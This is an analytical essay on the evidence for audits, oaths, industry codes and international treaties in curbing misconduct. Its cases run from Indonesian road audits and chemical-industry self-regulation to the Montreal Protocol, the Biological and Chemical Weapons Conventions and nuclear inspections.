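Where officials are corrupt, sending more auditors might only create more people to bribe. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) investigated this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. Government auditors normally checked around 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told, before construction began, that auditors would certainly come and read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

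He also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which project officials accounted for their spending. In others, villagers also received anonymous comment forms. To estimate what the finished roads had cost, engineers dug samples from them and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken compared these estimates with the villages' accounts and found that, on average, 24% of the reported spending was missing.

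The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, and villagers became somewhat more likely to discuss corruption there. But neither the invitations nor the comment forms measurably reduced the total amount missing.

The invitations reduced the money missing from labour costs but not from materials, which made up about three-quarters of spending. Olken suggests that free riding explains the difference. A labourer who checks his own pay keeps whatever he recovers, while someone who measures the gravel gets only one villager's share of a better road. Ostrom's herdsmen could also see one another's cows, whereas few people can judge how much rock lies under a finished road. The comment forms reduced losses in villages where schools distributed all of them, which prevented officials from giving them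 mainly to their supporters.

Almost 20% of spending still went missing even where an audit was certain. Auditors found faults in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were problems such as missing receipts or improper tendering, which could not prove a crime. Some officials may also have switched to favours that the auditors did not examine. The project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others. Any rule that covers a fixed list of acts encourages this kind of substitution.

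Prosecutions were rare, so the main penalty for theft was disgrace. Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages where the head faced an election within two years. Audits had a greater effect when villagers could soon vote an official out, so this safeguard depended partly on voters who disapproved of theft.

### Small gains and irreversible harm

None of these harms had a threshold. Each false tax return does about as much damage as the last, and a regulator who misses a dirty plant one year can catch it the next. The same percentages are much more worrying if one failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose 20 people or firms each have one chance to do something irreversible, and each independently misbehaves as often as the participants in the tax game or the auditors in Gujarat did.

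| Behaviour | Rate without the remedy | Rate with it | Chance that none of 20 does it, without the remedy | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under-reporting income (best oath)** | 31.3% | 18.5% | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| **Reporting no income at all (best oath)** | 9.4% | 4.8% | 14% | 37% |
| **Falsely reporting a reading as compliant (new audit system)** | 29% | 5% | 0.1% | 33% |

The new audit system reduced misconduct by a much larger proportion than the best oath did, but it would still leave a two-in-three chance that at least one of the 20 failed. The table does not show that audits work better than oaths in general, since the people in the two trials faced different temptations. It does suggest that neither result would be good enough at a single-actor threshold, where an improvement of eight percentage points, whether in reported income or in missing road money, would hardly help.

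The same oath could be valuable where harm begins once a cumulative total passes a threshold. It reduced the share of tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. If a pollutant accumulated in proportion to such losses, a threshold 20 years away would instead be reached in about 38 years. That would be a large benefit from a one-sentence oath, but only if the effect lasted, and the effect of the appeal in Kyoto wore off before the end of one summer.

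Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. Someone who stands to gain millions has more reason to break an oath than someone who owes 24 pence, but a person who would hide a few pence from the Red Cross might recoil from releasing a dangerous organism. The effect on audits is equally uncertain, because a firm with more to hide can offer larger bribes, while a government that fears a catastrophe can pay for more inspectors.

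### Remedies that weaken one another

A weak remedy is still worth having if it costs little and does not displace a stronger one. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019), which reports the experiments behind Chater and Loewenstein's warning, found such displacement. Its six experiments included one with people involved in policymaking. The option of a green-electricity nudge reduced support for a carbon tax, even though a government could have adopted both.

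Hagmann and his co-authors think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem cheaply. That would explain why support for the tax recovered once participants knew how little the nudge would achieve. The participants did not turn against the nudge, which suggests the harm comes from exaggerating a small remedy, not from using it.

Seth Werfel had found a similar effect in Japan, in survey experiments published in 2017. People asked to report their own energy-saving actions became less supportive of a tax increase on carbon emissions. But Sparkman, Attari and Weber concluded in 2021 that drawing attention to personal behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. All three teams studied energy or climate, and measured support for policies in surveys, where a change of mind has no consequences. Their results cannot show whether an oath for biologists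 would make people less willing to license laboratories.

A penalty can also weaken conscience. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for extra care rather than imposing on the staff. Lateness stayed at the higher rate after the centres abolished the fine.

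In Kyoto, by contrast, people kept saving electricity after the higher price ended. One possible reason is that the Haifa fine replaced an obligation parents already felt towards teachers they knew, while most households had probably never felt guilty about running an air conditioner in the afternoon. The fine was also small enough to be a bargain. A regulator who attaches a modest charge to conduct that professionals already consider shameful may therefore increase it, and withdrawing the charge may not restore the shame.

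## Statistical studies of treaties and industry self-regulation

Governments choose whether to sign treaties, and most firms choose whether to accept an industry code, so researchers cannot assign membership at random. Instead, they compare members with non-members afterwards and try to work out how the members would have behaved if they had not joined.

### Why joining is a poor test

Suppose 80 of 100 states have no interest in a new weapon, and each has a 1% chance of building it anyway. The other 20 want it, and each has a 50% chance. A treaty against the weapon attracts 75 of the uninterested states and five of the interested ones. Even if the treaty changes no state's behavior, on average 4% of members will build the weapon, compared with 38% of non-members. A researcher who attributed this difference to the treaty would wrongly conclude that it cut members' chance of building the weapon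 by about nine-tenths.

Researchers can reduce this error by comparing only states with similar wealth, rivals and governments. They can also measure how much each state's conduct changed after it joined, and subtract the change over the same years in states that stayed out. But neither method works well when a government changes its mind before joining. A new government that has just abandoned a weapons programme may sign a treaty to advertise that decision, and researchers who compare its conduct before and after signing will then wrongly credit the treaty.

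States also choose what their treaties demand, so they may comply because the demands are easy to meet. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* against scholars they called the managerial school. These scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little threat of punishment, and concluded that breaches usually come from vague wording or a lack of means, so help and discussion work better than penalties. The paper compares this reasoning to that of a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, counts very few wrong notes at the next concerts, and decides that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

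A treaty's depth of cooperation is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% if they had no agreement, and each can punish cheating by suspending the treaty. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

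Several famous treaties look shallow by this standard. The SALT II arms agreement let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, so both could comply while largely carrying out existing plans. In trade, by contrast, penalties grew stronger as commitments grew deeper. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, which took over in 1995, authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

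Downs and colleagues admit that some arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, though they doubt how deep the cuts were, given that the Soviet political system was collapsing. The trade example also has another explanation, which is that governments that had come to want freer trade may have accepted both deeper cuts to trade barriers and stronger penalties for that reason. Their argument is a good reason not to infer from high compliance that penalties are unnecessary, but it does not show how much difference penalties make.

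### What treaties achieve on average

The broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties is by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They screened about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that had evaluated a treaty quantitatively. Only 82 gave enough detail to pool, and these covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with a co-author, Mathieu Poirier, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

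Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but the team found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

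Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties for states or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also appeared to do better, perhaps because negotiators at large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it, or because small groups already agree.

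This supports binding safeguards, but studies found larger effects when they measured a treaty's impact at signing than when they measured it at ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues infer that successful treaties work mainly through socialisation and norms, and less through the slower legal process. On this account, negotiating a rule can itself change values, because officials meet repeatedly, campaigners take part and newspapers pay attention, so governments may come to see some conduct as unacceptable before any law forbids it.

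The timing of an effect is only indirect evidence of what officials believed. A government that had already changed course might sign when its enthusiasm was highest, which would produce the same pattern without socialisation. A government might also start adjusting at signing because it expects penalties later, so enforcement could matter even though the effects appear before the treaty has legal force.

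The pooling method also measures the strength of the evidence for a treaty's benefit rather than the size of that benefit. The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a treaty cuts pollution by 5% and the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, Z is 2. Four times as much data would typically halve the standard error and raise Z to 4, although the treaty had achieved no more. Trade treaties may look better partly because governments record trade in great detail every year.

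Failure to detect an effect also does not show that there was none. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers may have studied some of these treaties too little to detect a benefit, but still conclude that future treaties without enforcement, outside trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort. The evidence is too limited to support such a general conclusion, but it does justify asking anyone who proposes such a treaty why they expect it to do better than the others.

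The null result for security treaties is a particularly weak guide for dangerous technologies. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the project grew out of an interest in health. The plan also listed comparisons by policy area and enforcement, so the team is less likely to have picked them to suit the results. But a treaty could enter the sample only if somebody had already evaluated it quantitatively, which favours treaties whose effects appear in yearly statistics over bans on weapons that nobody has yet built.

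### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

There are more cases to study with nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All of these states except South Sudan have nuclear weapons, while none of the more than 180 members that promised not to acquire them has any today.

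Selection could explain much of this contrast, because a government that wants nuclear weapons has a good reason to stay out of the treaty. But the treaty could also have changed what states did. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives the optimists' explanation that inspections reassure each member about what the others are doing and make cheating riskier, while domestic politics adds pressure to comply. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

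In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from differences between the states that join and those that don't. They used each state's record on other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make treaty commitments, then compared NPT members with non-members of similar inclination. In this comparison, members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

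Correcting for a government's general willingness to sign treaties gives better evidence than a simple count, but a government might join dozens of agreements on trade and human rights and avoid only the NPT because it had a nuclear weapons programme to protect. The correction removes selection bias only to the extent that governments join the NPT for reasons similar to those for joining other treaties.

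Few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so the size of any treaty's effect is hard to estimate. Suppose 200 states each have a 0.1% chance per year of starting a programme, and a treaty halves that chance. Over 20 years, the expected number of programmes is four without the treaty and two with it. But there would be two or fewer programmes about 24% of the time without the treaty and 68% of the time with it. A researcher who saw two programmes could not confidently tell whether the treaty had worked, even though halving the number would be a great achievement.

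CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 quantitative studies have reached varied results, and examines whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect at all. One obstacle is that nearly every state has joined, which leaves few non-members for comparison. The treaty may also affect non-members, for example if members refuse to sell them nuclear technology, in which case the comparison would understate what the treaty achieves.

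Treaty members also influence one another. If two rivals both want to avoid an arms race, the treaty and its inspections may help them coordinate, and if one left, the other might too. A statistical model that treats each government's decision as independent cannot capture this influence, although it may be the treaty's main benefit.

### Responsible Care

Chemical firms are easier to study because there are more of them and American law makes many report their toxic emissions. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's largest American trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to accept.

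The code listed more than 100 practices but set no targets for results. For instance, it required firms to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Firms assessed their own progress, and the code didn't require outside verification. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's 2000 study of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

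Andrew King and Michael Lenox used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same industry.

Members tended to be large, well known and dirtier than comparable firms. This selection would make the code look harmful in a simple comparison of pollution levels, even if it did some good. King and Lenox suggest that dirty firms had more to gain from the association's good name, which could serve as a smoke screen. This cannot be the whole explanation, since many members presumably belonged to the association before it adopted the code.

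The researchers measured how fast firms improved, so that members would not be judged by where they started. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress even if the code had contributed nothing.

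The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is weaker. Another of King and Lenox's tests controlled for every lasting difference between firms, so it depended mainly on the few that joined or left during the period. It still found slower relative improvement among members, but the result was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than their rivals. The safest conclusion is that the code brought no visible reduction in pollution beyond what other firms achieved.

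Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion about pollution in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimating that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But their companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about two-thirds. To correct for selection in the accident study, they used regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which firms would join. This correction works only if such pressure does not itself make plants safer, but firms under scrutiny for pollution may well take more care to prevent accidents too.

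If both results are right, firms put their effort where failure would harm them most. An explosion kills workers, destroys equipment and makes the news, whereas neighbours may never notice routine emissions. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. That encourages free riding, but a firm whose own plant explodes bears much of the losses itself.

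The industry later strengthened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade press, called the later compulsory compliance and auditing remarkable. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they also rely on the threat of regulation or pressure from outside groups. However, his emissions data end in 1996, before these changes, so they cannot show whether certification reduced pollution. The Gujarat trial suggests that certification's effect would depend heavily on who chose and paid the certifiers.

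King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, credited it with a large reduction in the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and they competed less. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Peer pressure may therefore have worked partly because companies knew the commission could act if they ignored it. This is a single case without a comparison group, so the evidence is only suggestive.

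### Averages and the worst case

King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because they are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. That was sensible for a study of pollution, but it meant the study did not measure the kind of disaster that had led to the code. The later accident results suggest that a programme can reduce a rarer harm even if it fails to reduce a common one. They do not show whether a programme would prevent another Bhopal, because ordinary accidents are far more frequent than disasters of that kind, and a practice that prevents small leaks may do nothing about a failure nobody has foreseen.

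An average can also hide the effect that matters most. Suppose a ban on a dangerous organism makes no difference to 99 states that never wanted it, but stops the one that did. A study of all 100 would find almost no average effect, although the ban had prevented a catastrophe. If the ban instead persuaded 50 states to tighten their laboratories but did not stop one determined government, the study would find a large average effect even though the danger might remain.

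The success of trade treaties is hard to transfer to treaties against irreversible technological harm. If one country raises its tariffs, its partners can raise theirs, and all of them can lower them again after the dispute. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with disarmament, where every state has an interest in whether any single state keeps its word, so independent inspection matters. Retaliating in kind against a state that has built a forbidden weapon would mean building more of them. Hoffman and colleagues found no average benefit from oversight, but they pooled all treaties outside trade and finance, so their result is weak evidence against weapons inspections.

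Average treaty effects are more informative about harms that occur when a cumulative total crosses a threshold, because the total matters more than any one state's conduct. If environmental treaties usually change emissions very little, a pollutant will keep accumulating at nearly the old rate, even if governments comply faithfully. The null result for environmental treaties is therefore more worrying than the one for security treaties.

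## Case histories of treaties: ozone, biological, chemical and nuclear

Averages across dozens of treaties are a poor guide to the few that deal with irreversible harm. The treaties on the ozone layer and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons differ in what they ban, who can check compliance and the consequences of a breach, and they have had very different results. With only four cases, it is easy to find an explanation that fits them all, so the best evidence comes from changes within a single treaty's history, such as a new inspection method or a gap in the rules.

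### Spray cans before the treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere. Sunlight breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. No government had yet restricted the gases, but American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The United States banned most of the remaining CFC sprays in 1978.

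That is a far larger response than the 3% saving that followed repeated appeals to households near Kyoto. One reason is that a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray did the same job for about the same price. Shoppers could also tell when they were buying an aerosol, but they could not see the CFCs that manufacturers used to blow foam for a sofa or clean a circuit board. Few would have given up a refrigerator to avoid CFCs.

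World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years after 1974. But most European governments did much less about aerosols than the United States, and other uses of CFCs kept growing. By the mid-1980s production was back to roughly its 1974 level, so consumers had delayed its growth by about a decade.

Their concern also indirectly affected the industry's position. American manufacturers had already lost most of the aerosol market and feared further national rules that their European competitors would escape. An international rule would at least bind both, and in 1986 the American industry dropped its opposition to one.

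### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first, industrial countries had only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and freeze their use of halons, which are fire-fighting chemicals. According to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, members revised these goals in London in 1990 and aimed to end all use of ozone-depleting substances by 2000. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* stresses that rich and poor countries had different timetables, but that both had binding, measurable commitments with set dates.

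Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list, and the faster schedule applies even to those who voted against it. Few treaties give a majority of states this power. A government can still avoid the schedule by leaving the treaty, but then it faces the treaty's trade restrictions.

These restrictions forbid members to trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In Barrett's model, they are the penalty that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. They also prevent manufacturers from moving production to a country that has not joined and selling back to members. The OECD calls this use of trade restrictions novel, and lists financing and compliance procedures among the treaty's main innovations. Rich countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers the cost of conversion in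 poorer countries, which also have more time to comply.

Governments report their own production and trade, and a ten-member committee handles suspected breaches first. Responses can range from technical help to a warning to the loss of treaty privileges, including the right to trade. In an early test, Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline for industrial countries. The other members restricted where it could export them, while foreign donors working through the World Bank paid to close its CFC factories, and production ended in 2000. The restrictions kept the aid from rewarding Russia for missing the deadline, and without the aid Russia might have left the treaty.

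By 2011 members had cut their combined consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98%, and developing countries had cut theirs by over 87%, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012). Most countries met most targets well ahead of schedule. They ended almost all use of chemicals whose production had been rising when they signed, so the treaty demanded a lot of them, although Downs and his colleagues would treat such easy compliance as a sign that a treaty demands little. In a model published by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues in 2009, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC production had grown by 3% a year. The model assumes that nobody would have reacted as the damage grew, so it gives an upper estimate of what the treaty achieved.

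### The unexpected CFC-11

The treaty banned nearly all CFC production worldwide from 2010, and countries reported making almost no CFC-11. Its concentration in the atmosphere should therefore have fallen steadily, at a pace set by natural breakdown and by leaks from old foam and refrigerators. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

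Researchers first had to rule out causes other than new production. Winds can change how fast air from the stratosphere mixes with air near the ground, and demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from their insulation. But the gap in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. Other industrial gases that arrived with the CFC-11 at a station in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. The increase in emissions was also too large and sudden for old buildings to explain easily.

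In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, questioned foam manufacturers in China, and most admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues published stronger evidence in 2019. They used readings from a South Korean island and a Japanese one, and traced the winds backwards to find where polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was around half of the global increase. Nobody could trace all of the rest, because many parts of the world have no monitoring station downwind.

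The Chinese government inspected foam factories, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted some of the people responsible. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the breach. No other government had imposed trade restrictions on China. Publicity and the prospect of facing the other members at each year's meeting seem to have been enough to prompt this response, although China also had its own reasons to suppress an illegal trade that undercut law-abiding firms.

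The breach lasted about seven years. If emissions were 13,000 tonnes a year too high throughout, the excess came to roughly 90,000 tonnes, or around 1% of all the CFC-11 ever produced, not counting what remained in the new foam. The ozone layer could withstand an excess of that size, but a treaty on mirror bacteria would fail if it took seven years to find and stop one laboratory.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

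The 2022 scientific assessment, summarised in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), found that ozone-depleting substances in the atmosphere were still declining. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the assessment's forecast that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

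A single year's ozone hole is a poor measure of progress. In 2025 the hole over Antarctica was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 it was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds, which prolonged the conditions that destroy ozone. The 2026 hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles. Newman estimated that the same weather would have made it one to two million square miles larger at the chemical levels of 2000, as The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports.

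The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Governments allowed this on the assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research in which feedstocks and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade. The debris presumably matters because satellites release metal particles as they burn up. If so, operators who responsibly clear their satellites from orbit would be adding slightly to another cumulative harm, ozone depletion.

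Support for checking is also weakening. The WMO warned in September 2026 that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At the members' meeting in Kigali that November, delegates discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. They also failed to agree on better licensing and on measures against illegal trade, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Measurements show more of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 in the air than countries' reports account for. In response, the members encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked their scientists for further analysis.

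They did agree on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The fund had a record $965 million for the previous three years, and the EIA estimated that it now needs between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion in its main scenarios, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The EIA is an advocate, and its estimate may be too high. But much of the fund's work now concerns HFCs, substitutes for CFCs that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The members agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs under the same treaty, so the fund has more work to pay for than before.

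### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile use. Members may keep them for peaceful purposes such as vaccine research. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China can each veto any action.

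The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three formal sponsors, but it expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes founded in the early 1970s that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. Its scientists prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax for use in weapons and tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant strains. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, later estimated that the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people. That figure is hard to confirm, but historians agree that the programme was the largest of its kind ever.

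Outsiders came close to discovering the Soviet biological weapons program in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but they had no right to visit, and some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. In 1994 Matthew Meselson of Harvard and colleagues showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on a single day. By then Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had admitted that the military was responsible.

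The first detailed account came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who had become troubled by the work and defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989. The British and American governments used his information to press for visits to four sites. These took place in January 1991, but the Soviet hosts concealed a great deal, which Alibekov helped to organise. He believed that the Americans had a secret programme too, until he joined a return visit to the United States at the end of 1991 and found abandoned buildings. He emigrated to America the next year, changed his name to Ken Alibek and described the Soviet programme in his book *Biohazard* (1999).

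Two men who acted from conscience, or had at least changed their minds, thus exposed the programme, a task the convention had assigned to nobody. But nobody could have counted on them to do so. Pasechnik left more than 14 years after the convention took effect. If two people in a workforce of 60,000 came forward, the rate was one in 30,000. A modern programme could be much smaller, and at the same rate, one with 50 people would have less than a 0.2% chance of producing even one informant. The people who knew most were also those the state had selected for loyalty.

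Yeltsin ordered an end to the former Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. Russia also agreed with Britain and the United States on mutual visits, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included Russia's main military laboratories. The U.S. State Department still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years from 1995 negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection has some force, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, and someone who keeps a small frozen sample can destroy everything else before a visit and regrow it afterwards. Yet inspectors in Iraq, who had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War,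 became suspicious when they found that the country had imported tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but admitted putting them into weapons only after a senior official defected that August.

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, including its verification, and asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI, but gave few details. In November 2026 the 189 member states still had no independent body able to verify compliance, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat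 spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures must deal with AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and equipment, as well as disease in people.

### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger means of checking compliance. Members must declare any chemical weapons and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also inspect commercial factories that handle chemicals of concern. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none has ever done so. Like the ozone treaty, the convention bars members from selling certain chemicals to countries outside it. Only four states have either not signed the convention or not ratified it.

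Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons, which together came to about 72,000 tonnes. Russia and the United States had a final deadline of April 2012, but Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both were late mostly because the work was expensive and dangerous. Inspectors were present throughout, and no other treaty has removed an entire declared class of weapons under international supervision.

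The stockpile a country declares may not be all it has. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships had carried away by the following summer. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. They also attributed several chlorine attacks to it. Using chlorine as a weapon is illegal, but no treaty could remove it from a country because it is an ordinary industrial chemical.

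The inspectors detected the breach because sarin leaves traces that laboratories can match to a particular method of production. Punishment was weaker than detection. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a renewal of the joint investigation in late 2017. The OPCW's members then gave the organisation its own power to identify culprits, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote. The United States and its allies also bombed Syrian sites in 2017 and 2018, outside the treaty's procedures. After rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors in. The OPCW then said it had information about more than 100 suspected sites, in addition to the 26 the old government had declared.

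The disarmament of 2013 and 2014 was probably still worthwhile. None of the later attacks killed as many people as the one at Ghouta, and the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals were no longer there when rebels captured Syrian bases. Because each attack kills a limited number of people, a treaty that prevents most attacks prevents most of the harm.

### What nuclear inspectors missed and found

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, unusual equipment. Until the 1990s, however, inspectors mostly checked that the material a government had declared was still where it should be. They had little chance of finding a site it had not declared.

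Iraq exploited this. It was a member, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. They had also built a plant elsewhere that separated uranium with large magnets, an inefficient method that most Western experts thought obsolete. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War, the Security Council had given inspectors wide powers and an Iraqi engineer had defected.

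The agency responded by using satellite images and other governments' intelligence, and by wiping surfaces in rooms to collect particles from materials people have handled there. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, under which a country reports much more of its nuclear industry and allows visits at short notice, including to places where it has declared no material. More than 140 countries have brought one into force, but doing so is voluntary, and a government can later stop applying it. Iran stopped in 2021 after applying the protocol for several years.

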